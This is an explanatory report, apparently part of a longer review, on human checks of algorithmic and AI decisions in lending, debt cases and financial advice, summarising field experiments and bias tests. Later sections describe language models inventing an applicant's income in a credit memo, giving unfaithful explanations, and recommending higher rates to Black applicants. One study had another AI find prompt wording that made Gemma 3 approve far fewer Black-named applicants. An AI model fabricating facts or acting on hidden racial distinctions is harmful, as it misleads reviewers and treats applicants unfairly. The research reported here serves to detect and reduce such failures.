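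Human checks had better results at Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies for which an AI suggested candidates and recruiters decided whom to contact. If the recruiters had contacted the AI's top suggestions, a woman in the database would have been about 70% as likely as a man to be contacted. The figure was 81% when recruiters ignored the list and searched by themselves, and 85% when they looked at the list first and then searched further.

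The portal hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the Commission's researchers displayed gender and let the generic AI take it into account. Hiding these details could explain part of the difference, and a bank can also remove them from the files its reviewers see. But the Danish recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The measure also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, so equal rates do not prove that the recruiters found the best-qualified people.

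### Monitoring overrides and results

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that banks and employers should stop relying on individual overseers to prevent discrimination. They propose clear rules on when and why staff should override the AI, mainly on matters that only a person can judge. Staff would record their reasons, and someone would review the overrides for bias. The researchers also want staff to see data on their own performance and biases, and organisations to examine the norms their staff follow.

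The study's most important proposal is to test both the AI and the final decisions for bias. Suppose a bank's model recommends approval for 70% of men and 70% of women, and staff refuse 5% of the recommended men and 10% of the recommended women. The bank then approves 66.5% of men and 63% of women, a difference that an audit of the model alone would miss.

Even with such figures, a bank may struggle to tell whether the AI influenced its staff. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. The Commission's researchers could compare their results with those of 460 professionals who had no AI, but a bank whose staff always see the recommendation has no comparison group. It could create one by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of applications until the employee has made a first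 decision.

The experiment casts doubt on relying on warnings alone, although it did not test any of the proposals. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. More specific information might work better, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found for parole decisions.

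Feedback on loan outcomes could also mislead bank staff, because repayment data exist only for approved loans. An employee would learn which of her loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so she might become too cautious.

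## Field evidence on loan officers who work with algorithms

The bankers in the European Commission's experiment chose between strangers in a loan game. Other researchers have studied real loans, and their results seem to conflict at first. Software working alone earned an American car lender more than its staff did, while staff at an Asian microloan company improved on an algorithm when they had the right information. Most of this research measures what lenders earned or lost, and it provides much weaker evidence of how often they refused good applicants.

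### Staff against software in car loans

The strongest evidence that software can make better loans than people comes from an American company that finances cars for people with poor credit. From the end of 2012, it randomly assigned each application either to an underwriter, who assessed and priced the loan, or to a program that did the same job on its own. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

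Both figures are relative. An early draft of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), reports the absolute rates. About 23.5% of the loans that people underwrote ended in default, and the program's default rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower. On completed loans, the underwriters' profit was 26.4% of the money invested, and the program's was about 2.5 percentage points higher.

Some of the extra profit came from customers paying higher interest rates. In this market, a car dealer collects bids from several lenders and picks one, and the underwriter earns a commission. A low interest rate helps her win the loan but makes it less profitable for her employer. The underwriters' rates were 0.44 percentage points lower than the program's, which saves a customer about 44 dollars a year on a debt of 10,000 dollars. The program's loans defaulted less often despite their higher rates, so it probably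 also predicted risk more accurately.

The company also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Underwriters' loans bunched at that limit, where underwriters were 6.4 times as likely as the program to accept a loan. Their loans there were 40% more likely to default within three years, and the program's profit advantage grew to 24.7%. An underwriter who wants to make a doubtful loan can reduce it until it just meets the rule. A lender could reduce this problem by changing how it pays underwriters, without replacing them.

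On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the program did about equally well. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the program's stayed fairly stable. In the draft, the program's profit advantage reached 20.8% among borrowers who had low credit scores, high debts for their income and a past bankruptcy. This counts against the argument that difficult cases need a person, but these cases were difficult because the underwriter had to weigh many recorded numbers together. In the case of the German borrower with the severance payment, the decisive fact was missing from the form, so weighing the recorded numbers better would not have revealed it.

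The experiment compared people alone with software alone, so it can't show what happens when an employee reviews the software's decisions. The company assigned applications at random, but the data cover only the loans it won, a small share of the million or so it bid on each year. If the software's higher prices drove some customers to other lenders, the two groups of loans may differ. The two groups had about the same number of loans, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers had no data on applicants the company refused.

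### When the economy changes

The car lender's program worked in a stable economy. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied what happened to automated underwriting when COVID-19 arrived. She used records that American lenders must publish when they sell bundles of car loans to investors. These records show whether software or a person underwrote each loan. Some lenders, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, rely almost entirely on software, while others, such as Toyota's finance arm, use both software and people.

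Lenders tend to let software approve the easy cases, so a simple comparison of default rates would make the software look better than it is. Khoei addressed this problem by studying the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the share of loans that software underwrote jumped at certain credit scores (720 at Nissan, 660 and 700 at Volkswagen). Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly alike, so the jump works somewhat like random assignment. She compared 179,968 new-car loans within 20 points of these thresholds.

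Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults. Afterwards, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three.

Those effect sizes are hard to take at face value, though their direction is more credible. Only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold changed who underwrote the loan for only 8 or 9 borrowers in 100. The method attributes the whole difference in defaults between the two sides to those few borrowers, so a gap of one percentage point becomes an estimate of about 12 points, and any error in the gap grows by the same factor.

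Khoei's second comparison gives more plausible numbers. Default rates rose more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people, by 1.2 points within one year and 2.6 points within three years. The increase was largest among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. She adjusted for credit score, income, vehicle and state, but the lenders were still different companies, and the pandemic may have affected their customers differently for other reasons.

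After the pandemic began, human underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans than the software did, and lent less relative to the car's value. Khoei thinks they realised that government relief had inflated credit scores, and that they anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit hardest. The data include the loan terms but not the reasons for them, so the underwriters may just have been nervous, which would have worked about as well in that situation. The gap in defaults between human and software underwriting later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data.

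At a 2026 conference, Khoei presented human underwriters as a safeguard for when models fail. To serve that purpose, they have to be kept on in good years. During the pandemic, lenders that used both software and human underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people, because their underwriters were already busy and new ones take time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over loans.

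### Staff who can overrule an algorithm

In most banks that use AI for credit, employees see a recommendation and decide how to use it. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on this arrangement. Loan evaluators made an initial decision of their own, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

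The final decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Showing the reasons helped when evaluators had plenty of information but made the collaboration less valuable when they had little. This makes sense if people need other facts to check a reason against, and without them may accept it just because it sounds plausible.

In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that its reasons did not fit together. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing her steady job and clean repayment record as the main factors.

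ASU News says the officers were "encouraged" to evaluate the AI critically, but Lu doesn't mention this when summarizing the experiment in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. Making a decision before seeing the recommendation may have had a similar effect, because an evaluator who has already approved an applicant will notice if the algorithm rejects her. Lu and other colleagues tested explicit prompts in two later microloan experiments. In one, guiding evaluators to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances made their decisions more accurate. In the other, telling evaluators that they were the main authority made them process information more deeply, without making their decisions worse.

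The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, which is the most important finding for a refused customer. Lu calls the decisions fairer in this sense. The finding doesn't show that the evaluators treated different groups of applicants equally.

A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company did look at differences between men and women. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. With both, they connected new details with facts they had overlooked, their predictions became more accurate, and gender gaps shrank.

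#### A random check at LendingClub

A bank can also have people check only some of the algorithm's decisions. The online lender LendingClub picked some borrowers at random for manual verification after its algorithm had set their interest rate. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, used LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

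Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases improved on the algorithm's predictions of who would default. A higher rate can itself cause defaults by making the loan harder to repay, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether this explained the result. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly recognised risk that the algorithm had missed.

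Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification can also give reviewers new information. An article on Harvard's D3 site describes LendingClub staff contacting employers to confirm that borrowers worked there. A reviewer who learns that a borrower has left her job has information the algorithm lacked, and needs no special judgment to use it.

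The same article cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers selected for verification did not complete it because they never responded. If this also happened among the borrowers LendingClub selected at random, those who remained were no longer a random group. People with other offers may have dropped out, while people who badly needed the money sent in their documents. Some of the extra risk that the reviewers seemed to detect could then be a result of these dropouts.

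LendingClub has since automated much of this work. McDonald (2025), in *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI*, reports that the company expects the change to add 9,000 loans a year. The increase would make sense if the paperwork had been driving borrowers away.

### What soft information adds and incentives take away

The most detailed evidence on why officers help or harm comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then on AI alone, and brought officers back in mid-2023. The AI now recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

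The data cover 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers approved about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, whereas the AI had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's recommendation. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

#### How the estimate works

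Nobody can observe what a loan would have earned under terms that the borrower never got. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much and been equally likely to default. In their example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. They assume that under the AI's terms he would have taken 50,000 and the company would have earned 3,491.

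But he could have borrowed the full 100,000 under the AI's limit too. The company would then have earned about 6,980 yuan at the AI's higher interest rate, so the officer's decision would have cost it about 1,050 yuan. The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more, but that may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who need more money. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers take a fixed amount whenever the limit allows, their results became much weaker. The finding that officers add value on average is therefore less certain than the findings on when they add more or less.

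#### When officers did better or worse

The company required officers to write down their reasons, so the researchers could see what soft information the officers had used. The table converts the estimated effects into yuan per 100,000 lent. Each figure compares the officer's contribution to profit in that situation with her contribution to other loans.

| Situation | Change in the officer's contribution |
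|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would support him | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | +220 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,000 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans that day than colleagues usually had | −700 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
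| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −230 |

The largest numbers are in the lower half of the table, so a lender might gain more by removing bad influences on its officers than by asking them to collect more soft information. But some of the labels are debatable. Chen and colleagues treat officers' lower contributions on loans to borrowers with other debts as a sign of algorithm aversion. They reason that the AI is better at such complicated cases and that officers should know this. The officers could equally have trusted the AI and been bad at judging these borrowers.

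In July 2024 the company began giving the default rate of officers' loans the same weight in their evaluations as the number of loans they approved. Notes on family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and the penalty for shared origins was no longer significant. But the losses the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue increased. Officers who are held accountable for bad loans may trust their own judgment more, even when the AI's is better.

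#### An earlier experiment with a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, also studied business credit. Their 428 lenders were companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from the same AI-based service. A random half also got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower a customer's limit using their expertise and private information.

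Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. The extra discretion helped only with private firms that had neither public accounts nor social media pages. Where several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but also won more orders, which they may have considered a fair trade.

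Every lender could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The slider may also have helped just by making lenders reconsider each limit. The human advantage disappears once a firm has a social media page, so it depends on what data the model can get and may not last. Chen and colleagues, citing Sutherland among others, similarly warn that AI may learn to quantify some soft information.

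#### Local knowledge in mortgage lending

A comparison of human loan officers suggests soft information can matter for consumers too. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes a 2026 working paper by Jiang, Lee and Maingi on millions of American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Officers who worked in the borrower's county refused 3.6% of home-purchase applications, compared with 5.6% for officers elsewhere. For refinancing, the rates were 11.5% and 16.5%.

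Default rates were similar or slightly lower on the loans that local officers handled, so the remote officers' caution does not seem to have protected lenders. A local officer may know, for instance, that a large employer in the area prefers contractors to salaried staff, so an income that looks unstable on paper is reliable.

Local knowledge explains only part of the difference in refusals. The researchers estimate that having a local officer raises the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. These estimates are well below the raw gaps of 2 and 5 points, probably because local and remote officers handle somewhat different applications. UCLA Anderson Review calculates that the estimated effects amount to about 70,000 more approved purchases and nearly 200,000 more approved refinancings over the two years.

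The paper also estimates that, among people with poor credit who wanted to refinance, up to 15% looked too risky from their recorded numbers but deserved a loan. Local officers avoided about half of these mistaken refusals. The study did not test AI, but it shows that a lender can lose good borrowers when its staff judge only by the recorded numbers. Reviewers in a distant office may have little other information.

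#### When applicants use AI to write

Soft information that applicants supply in writing may be losing its value. Lu describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who used a language model to write theirs. At 15 to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60 to 75%, the applications looked so similar that evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve, and the quality of their lending fell.

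*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* estimates that applicants' use of ChatGPT more than doubles lenders' false positive rate, raising it by 8.3 percentage points, if lenders don't change how they judge applications. Written text is easier to polish than a conversation or a payslip, which weakens the case for free-text boxes on loan forms. A box can still help an applicant who uses it to state a fact that the bank can check.

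### Why the results differ

The results for the car lender's program and Lu's evaluators are compatible, because a person who is less accurate than an algorithm overall can still improve its decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes the right recommendation on 90 of 100 applications and an officer working alone would get 80 right. If she has extra information about 6 of the algorithm's 10 mistakes and overrules it only on those, 96 decisions are correct. She loses that gain if she also overturns six or more correct recommendations.

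Officers therefore need a way to tell when to overrule the algorithm. Lu's evaluators could look for reasons that did not fit together. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant, and the LendingClub reviewers could check documents. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had none of these aids, which may be why they gained nothing from the AI.

Incentives also matter, and they vary between lenders. The car underwriters earned a commission, and the Chinese officers worked in a department that displayed everyone's progress on a large screen. The results partly reflect how these lenders manage people, so they may not carry over to a bank that pays its reviewers a fixed salary.

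A sudden change in the economy is a different problem because it makes an algorithm misjudge many borrowers in the same direction at once. An officer could see the risk in lending to an airline employee in April 2020 just from reading the news. But a manager could read the same news and tighten the rules for everyone in an afternoon. Khoei's results show that lenders without human underwriters did worse, but they don't show that a person had to look at each loan.

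### What is good for the lender and what is good for the customer

Profit and default rates can improve even when a bank rejects more applicants who would have repaid. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans, gaining 500 euros on each one that is repaid and losing 4,500 on each default. If 50 borrowers default, it earns 250,000 euros. If a reviewer refuses the 100 riskiest applicants, of whom 20 would have defaulted, the default rate falls from 5% to 3.3% and profit rises to 300,000 euros, but 80 people who would have repaid do not get a loan.

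Suppose instead that a reviewer approves 100 applicants whom the software would have refused, and 8 of them default. The bank earns another 10,000 euros, and 92 people get loans and repay them. But the default rate rises from 5% to about 5.3%, so a researcher who looked only at defaults would conclude that the reviewer had done harm.

Most of the studies could not detect either effect, because they had data only on approved loans. The Chinese lender does not keep records of rejected applications, for privacy reasons. In its data, the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. Very few borrowers in the sample defaulted, so many of those refusals might have been wrongful. However, the company's collectors sometimes try to shame borrowers into paying by contacting their relatives or business partners, and someone who repays under that pressure may still have been unable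 to afford the loan.

Lenders' and customers' interests also diverge over interest rates. Jansen and colleagues count the underwriters' lower rates as a cost, which they were for the lender, but the borrowers got cheaper loans. The Chinese officers also charged less than the AI recommended, partly because of competition from other lenders. At LendingClub, human review made loans more expensive. If the reviewers judged risk correctly, the higher rates were justified on average. But Woo and colleagues accept that the increases may partly reflect plain caution, and a borrower whom LendingClub randomly picked for review would have paid for that caution while an identical borrower did not.

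There is even less evidence on fairness between groups. Gender gaps shrank in Lu and Zhang's experiment, but people can also add their own biases. In another microloan study that Lu summarises, human evaluators favoured women, and algorithms trained on their decisions were less biased than the evaluators, even though nobody had designed the algorithms to be fair.

None of these studies tests a review that a refused customer requests, which is the safeguard many of the new laws rely on. In every study, the lender or the researchers chose which cases a person would see. A customer who requests a review can bring new evidence, but the reviewer knows that the bank has already said no, so the results may differ from those in these studies.

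| Study | Loans | Comparison | Main result | Evidence on wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Car loans, United States | Staff alone or software alone, at random | Software earned 10.2% more, with 6.8% fewer defaults | None |
| Khoei | Car loans, United States | Staff or software, before and after COVID-19 | Similar at first, then more defaults with software | None |
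| Wang and colleagues | Loan applications in a field experiment | Staff with an algorithm, or either alone | Staff with the algorithm did best | Fewer wrongful refusals |
| Lu and Zhang | Microloans, Asia | Staff with an algorithm, or the algorithm alone | Fewer defaults if staff had rich information and explanations | None reported |
| Woo and colleagues | Personal loans, United States | Algorithm with or without a human check | Higher interest rates and better prediction of default | None |
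| Jiang, Lee and Maingi, in UCLA Anderson Review | Mortgages, United States | Local or remote officers, no test of AI | Purchase refusals of 3.6% and 5.6%, with similar defaults | Local officers avoided about half of mistaken refusals in subprime refinancing |
| Chen and colleagues | **Business** loans, China | Officers' decisions or the AI's recommendations | Slightly higher estimated profit, but lower on 43% of loans | Indirect, since officers approved many applicants the AI would have refused |
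| Costello and colleagues | **Business** trade credit | More or less discretion, at random | Lower risk, but only with very opaque private firms | None |

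## Human checks on AI-written advice and case files

Loan officers in the field studies mostly had one recommendation to accept or change, whereas generative AI gives an employee a page of text. Each sentence can contain a different error, and the page can read well even when an important fact is missing.

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), researchers had four AI agents write investment memos of 900 to 1,200 words from fixed sets of documents. They split each memo into claims, used an automated check to compare the claims with the documents, and had people audit that check. Suppose a credit memo contains 40 claims and an employee needs 30 seconds to look up each one. Checking them all takes 20 minutes, compared with about four minutes to read the memo.

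AI can introduce errors even when it is only rewording text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite complaints about American financial firms and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of the sample, and the other in 11.7%. The gap between these figures is a reason not to leave the checking to a second model.

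### A credit memo with an invented income

Suppose a woman applies for a loan at a bank that refuses anyone whose loan repayments would exceed 35% of net income. A generative model reads her file and drafts a memo that recommends refusal. According to the memo, she earns 2,350 euros a month and would have to repay 940, which is 40% of her income. Her payslips show 2,850 euros, so the true share is 33% and she qualifies.

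An employee who reads only the memo will find nothing wrong, because the income is plausible, the division is correct and the recommendation follows from the bank's rule. She has to open other documents to find the error.

| In the memo | What the reviewer must open | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Net income of 2,350 euros a month | The latest payslips | 2,850 euros |
| 640 euros a month for existing loans | The credit bureau report | 640 euros |
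| 300 euros a month for the new loan | The loan offer | 300 euros |
| Repayments at 40% of income | Nothing, since she can recalculate it | 33% with the correct income |
| No mention of a car loan she has paid off | A letter from the car lender | Existing repayments are now 460 euros |

The error in the last row is the hardest to find. The figure of 640 euros matches the credit bureau's report, which is older than the letter. A reviewer who checked every sentence against its source would approve this one, and she would have no reason to open a letter that the memo doesn't mention. The omission matters too, because repayments of 760 euros would be 32% of even the invented income, and the applicant would qualify.

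Searching the file for "2,350" would be quicker than reading the payslips, but a match would not prove that the AI had interpreted the figure correctly. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives the example of a client who orders 234,000 shares of Tesla and an AI agent that gets the number right but treats it as an amount in dollars.

It would probably help if the employee noted the income and debts from the documents before she opened the memo. She would then notice at once if a figure in the memo differed.

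### The stated reason and the true cause

A refusal letter can also give the wrong reason even when every fact in it is correct. If a predictive model scored the applicant, statistical methods can estimate how far each characteristic moved the score, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that neither loan officers nor applicants read the resulting list of numbers. A language model can turn the list into sentences, but they will be fluent whether or not they follow from the numbers, and the paper warns that an ungrounded rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one.

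If the language model also made the decision, there may be no such list. The model's explanation is then more generated text, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that it is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Asking for an explanation may even change the decision. In the tests for *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations still helped other models predict what the first model would do in similar cases, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

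A bank can test a stated reason by changing the relevant input and running the case again. Suppose a letter gives an applicant's income of 24,000 euros as the reason for refusal. If the bank enters 31,000 euros and the system still refuses her, that increase alone would not have changed the decision. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) similarly compared the factors that models named with the measured influence of each factor, partly on loan repayment data.

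But income may still have been one of the causes. If she falls short of the minimum income and also exceeds the debt limit, correcting only one leaves the refusal in place. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) discusses decisions like this, which have several sufficient causes. A letter that gives only her income as the reason is true, but she could raise her income and be refused again. The reviewer should therefore look for a set of changes that would reverse the decision. The legal duty to explain a refusal is also meant to give the customer this information.

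### AI help for people who review debt cases

The best evidence on checking documents with generative AI comes from a court. When a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment. In Los Angeles, debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They spend about four minutes on each case.

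*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a debt buyer. In 4% of them, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

The researchers then built a tool that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it retrieves pages from the case file, picks out relevant quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear there. After this check, a language model, GPT-4.1, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes an explanation with links to the highlighted passages.

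To test the tool, the researchers had 66 law students take an 80-minute training course and review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students got the tool, and judged the answers against labels that at least two of three trained annotators had agreed on.

| Requirement | Tool alone | People without the tool | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment documented and recent enough to sue | 87% | 78% | 88% |
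| Balance documented from when the lender wrote off the debt | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address documented | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Every sale of the debt documented | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Valid sworn statement | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Amount requested consistent with the original complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% |

On average, people with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than people without it. They were only about one point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference the study did not show to be statistically significant.

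Worledge and colleagues report that assisted reviewers corrected most of the tool's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided reviewers had got the answer right. The averages imply that the assisted reviewers also introduced new mistakes. The tool was wrong on about 7.3 of every 100 requirements, and the assisted reviewers on about 6.3. If they corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes (at least 3.7), at most 3.6 remained, so they must have added at least 2.7 by rejecting correct recommendations.

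Most requirements were satisfied, so accuracy can hide how well people find defects. Reviewers in each group faced a mismatch between the two amounts 18 times. Those with the tool noticed the mismatch 17 times and those without the tool noticed it 11 times, although the two groups' overall accuracy on this requirement was nearly the same. With or without the tool, people noticed only three of six gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. These numbers are small, so they are only a hint that missing evidence is harder to find.

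The comparison was not entirely even, because the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out. Slower reviewers without the tool could therefore have been counted as missing defects they hadn't reached. The study also compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. The participants were new to the work, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds of cases.

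The method should suit the factual parts of a credit memo. Bank software that had to find a quote before writing a figure would probably not have invented an income of 2,350 euros. It could still have missed the letter from the car lender, because the court tool retrieves only four or ten pages for each requirement. A quote also would not show whether a borrower's plan to live on a severance payment is realistic.

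### An adviser's final say

A bank may also put an employee between the AI and the customer to make the AI's advice better or more welcome. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested both effects at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The AI was a neural network that predicted whether borrowers would default; it did not write text. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, and the AI's predictions served as investment advice.

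In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans, once before and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say, and their final recommendations agreed with the AI's only 70% of the time. Their accuracy differed from the AI's by three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the study could have missed a small loss or gain in quality.

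In the second stage, 130 customers decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with one. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved. On four loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice, and customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

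A third group received the banker's advice without knowing that AI had played a part. They followed it about as often as customers who knew, so customers seem to have been drawn to the banker rather than the combination of banker and AI. The effect was 21 percentage points for risky loans and not statistically significant for safer ones.

Involving a human can therefore raise trust in advice without improving the advice. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans that customers saw. In an online follow-up experiment, 87 participants received identical advice with the same stated accuracy of 70%, and they also followed it more when a banker had taken part. The researchers traced this partly to emotional trust, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions. Yet before seeing any advice, participants expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the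 time.

The extra trust helped the bank's customers because the advice was mostly good. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. That estimate uses the logarithm of payoffs, which gives near-total losses great weight, so the average gain in euros may have been much smaller.

The same trust would do harm if the advice were worse. Suppose a banker's involvement leads 110 more customers in 1,000 to follow a recommendation, regardless of whether it is right. If the advice is right 70% of the time, 77 of them benefit and 33 lose. If it is right only 40% of the time, 44 benefit and 66 lose.

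An adviser's name under AI-written advice could plausibly have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test this. The bankers spent about ten minutes on all ten loans, or about one minute each. If an adviser spends one minute on a page of text, the customer may trust it more even though the adviser had no time to open a source.

### Language models as mortgage officers

Researchers have tested language models for unequal treatment by giving them pairs of mortgage applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's race. Most banks do not use these models to decide on loans, and none of the tests included a human reviewer, so the tests mainly show what a reviewer might have to catch.

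*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models available in July 2024 on 197 simulated loan applications. When the application included income, debts and the applicant's race, every model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants on average. The gaps ranged from 5 to 32 basis points (0.05 to 0.32 percentage points). They were mostly smaller when the only clue to race was the university the applicant had attended.

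In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) based their test on 1,000 real loan applications. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. On a loan of 300,000 dollars, that adds about 1,050 dollars of interest in the first year. They found similar patterns across eight commercial models. In slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 10 basis points when only the applicant's name signalled race.

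A later test had a more encouraging result. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names, compared 1,500 pairs of applications with typically Black and typically white names. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Two other open models also showed no meaningful gap.

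| Test | Sign of race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Kazinnik, five models | Stated | Not comparable | 5 to 32 basis points |
| Cook and Kazinnik, five models | University | Not comparable | 1 to 16 basis points |
| Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Stated | 8.5 percentage points | 35 basis points |
| Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 percentage points | 10 basis points |
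| Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma 3 | Name | 0.1 points, not significant | Not tested |

These results do not necessarily conflict. The largest gaps appeared when researchers stated the applicant's race, which a bank would normally withhold. The 2026 test covered approvals but not interest rates, and the 2025 tests used models that are now old.

The wording of the instructions can reduce bias or bring it out. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3 still distinguished the two groups internally, and they had another AI search for instructions that would make this affect its decisions. One set of instructions, which told the model to consider names and "regional markers" but never mentioned race, led to approval rates of 37.6% for white names and 10.0% for Black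 names. Banks should therefore retest their systems for bias whenever they edit the instructions.

A person who reviews one application at a time can hardly see any of this. GPT-4 Turbo had to choose among rates half a percentage point apart, so a gap of 10 basis points could mean that one applicant in five paid an extra half point and the others paid the same. An offer of 6.5% instead of 6% looks ordinary in a single file, and the model can justify it with a credit score that is in fact slightly low. To see the difference, the reviewer would have to rerun the application under another name, and the bank would have to do this for hundreds of applications to tell a pattern from chance.

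An AI system can treat groups almost equally and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Priest also had three AI systems decide on the rewritten complaints. Outcomes differed by at most half a percentage point between writing styles typical of different ages, education levels and social classes. But when two versions of the same complaint differed only in style, the decisions on whether the customer should get money differed in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. A customer who complains in writing about a refused loan could face the same problem if the bank uses AI to sort complaints.

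### Getting from a chatbot to a person

The most useful human check on a chatbot is often a person the customer can ask instead. Hong Kong's opt-out clause covers this situation, and a bank can carry it out by printing a telephone number beside the chat window, adding a button that transfers the conversation, or letting the customer choose staff for all future enquiries. A transfer button is of little use if the bot first asks the customer to rephrase her question three times, or if the employee who takes over can only read out the same help pages.

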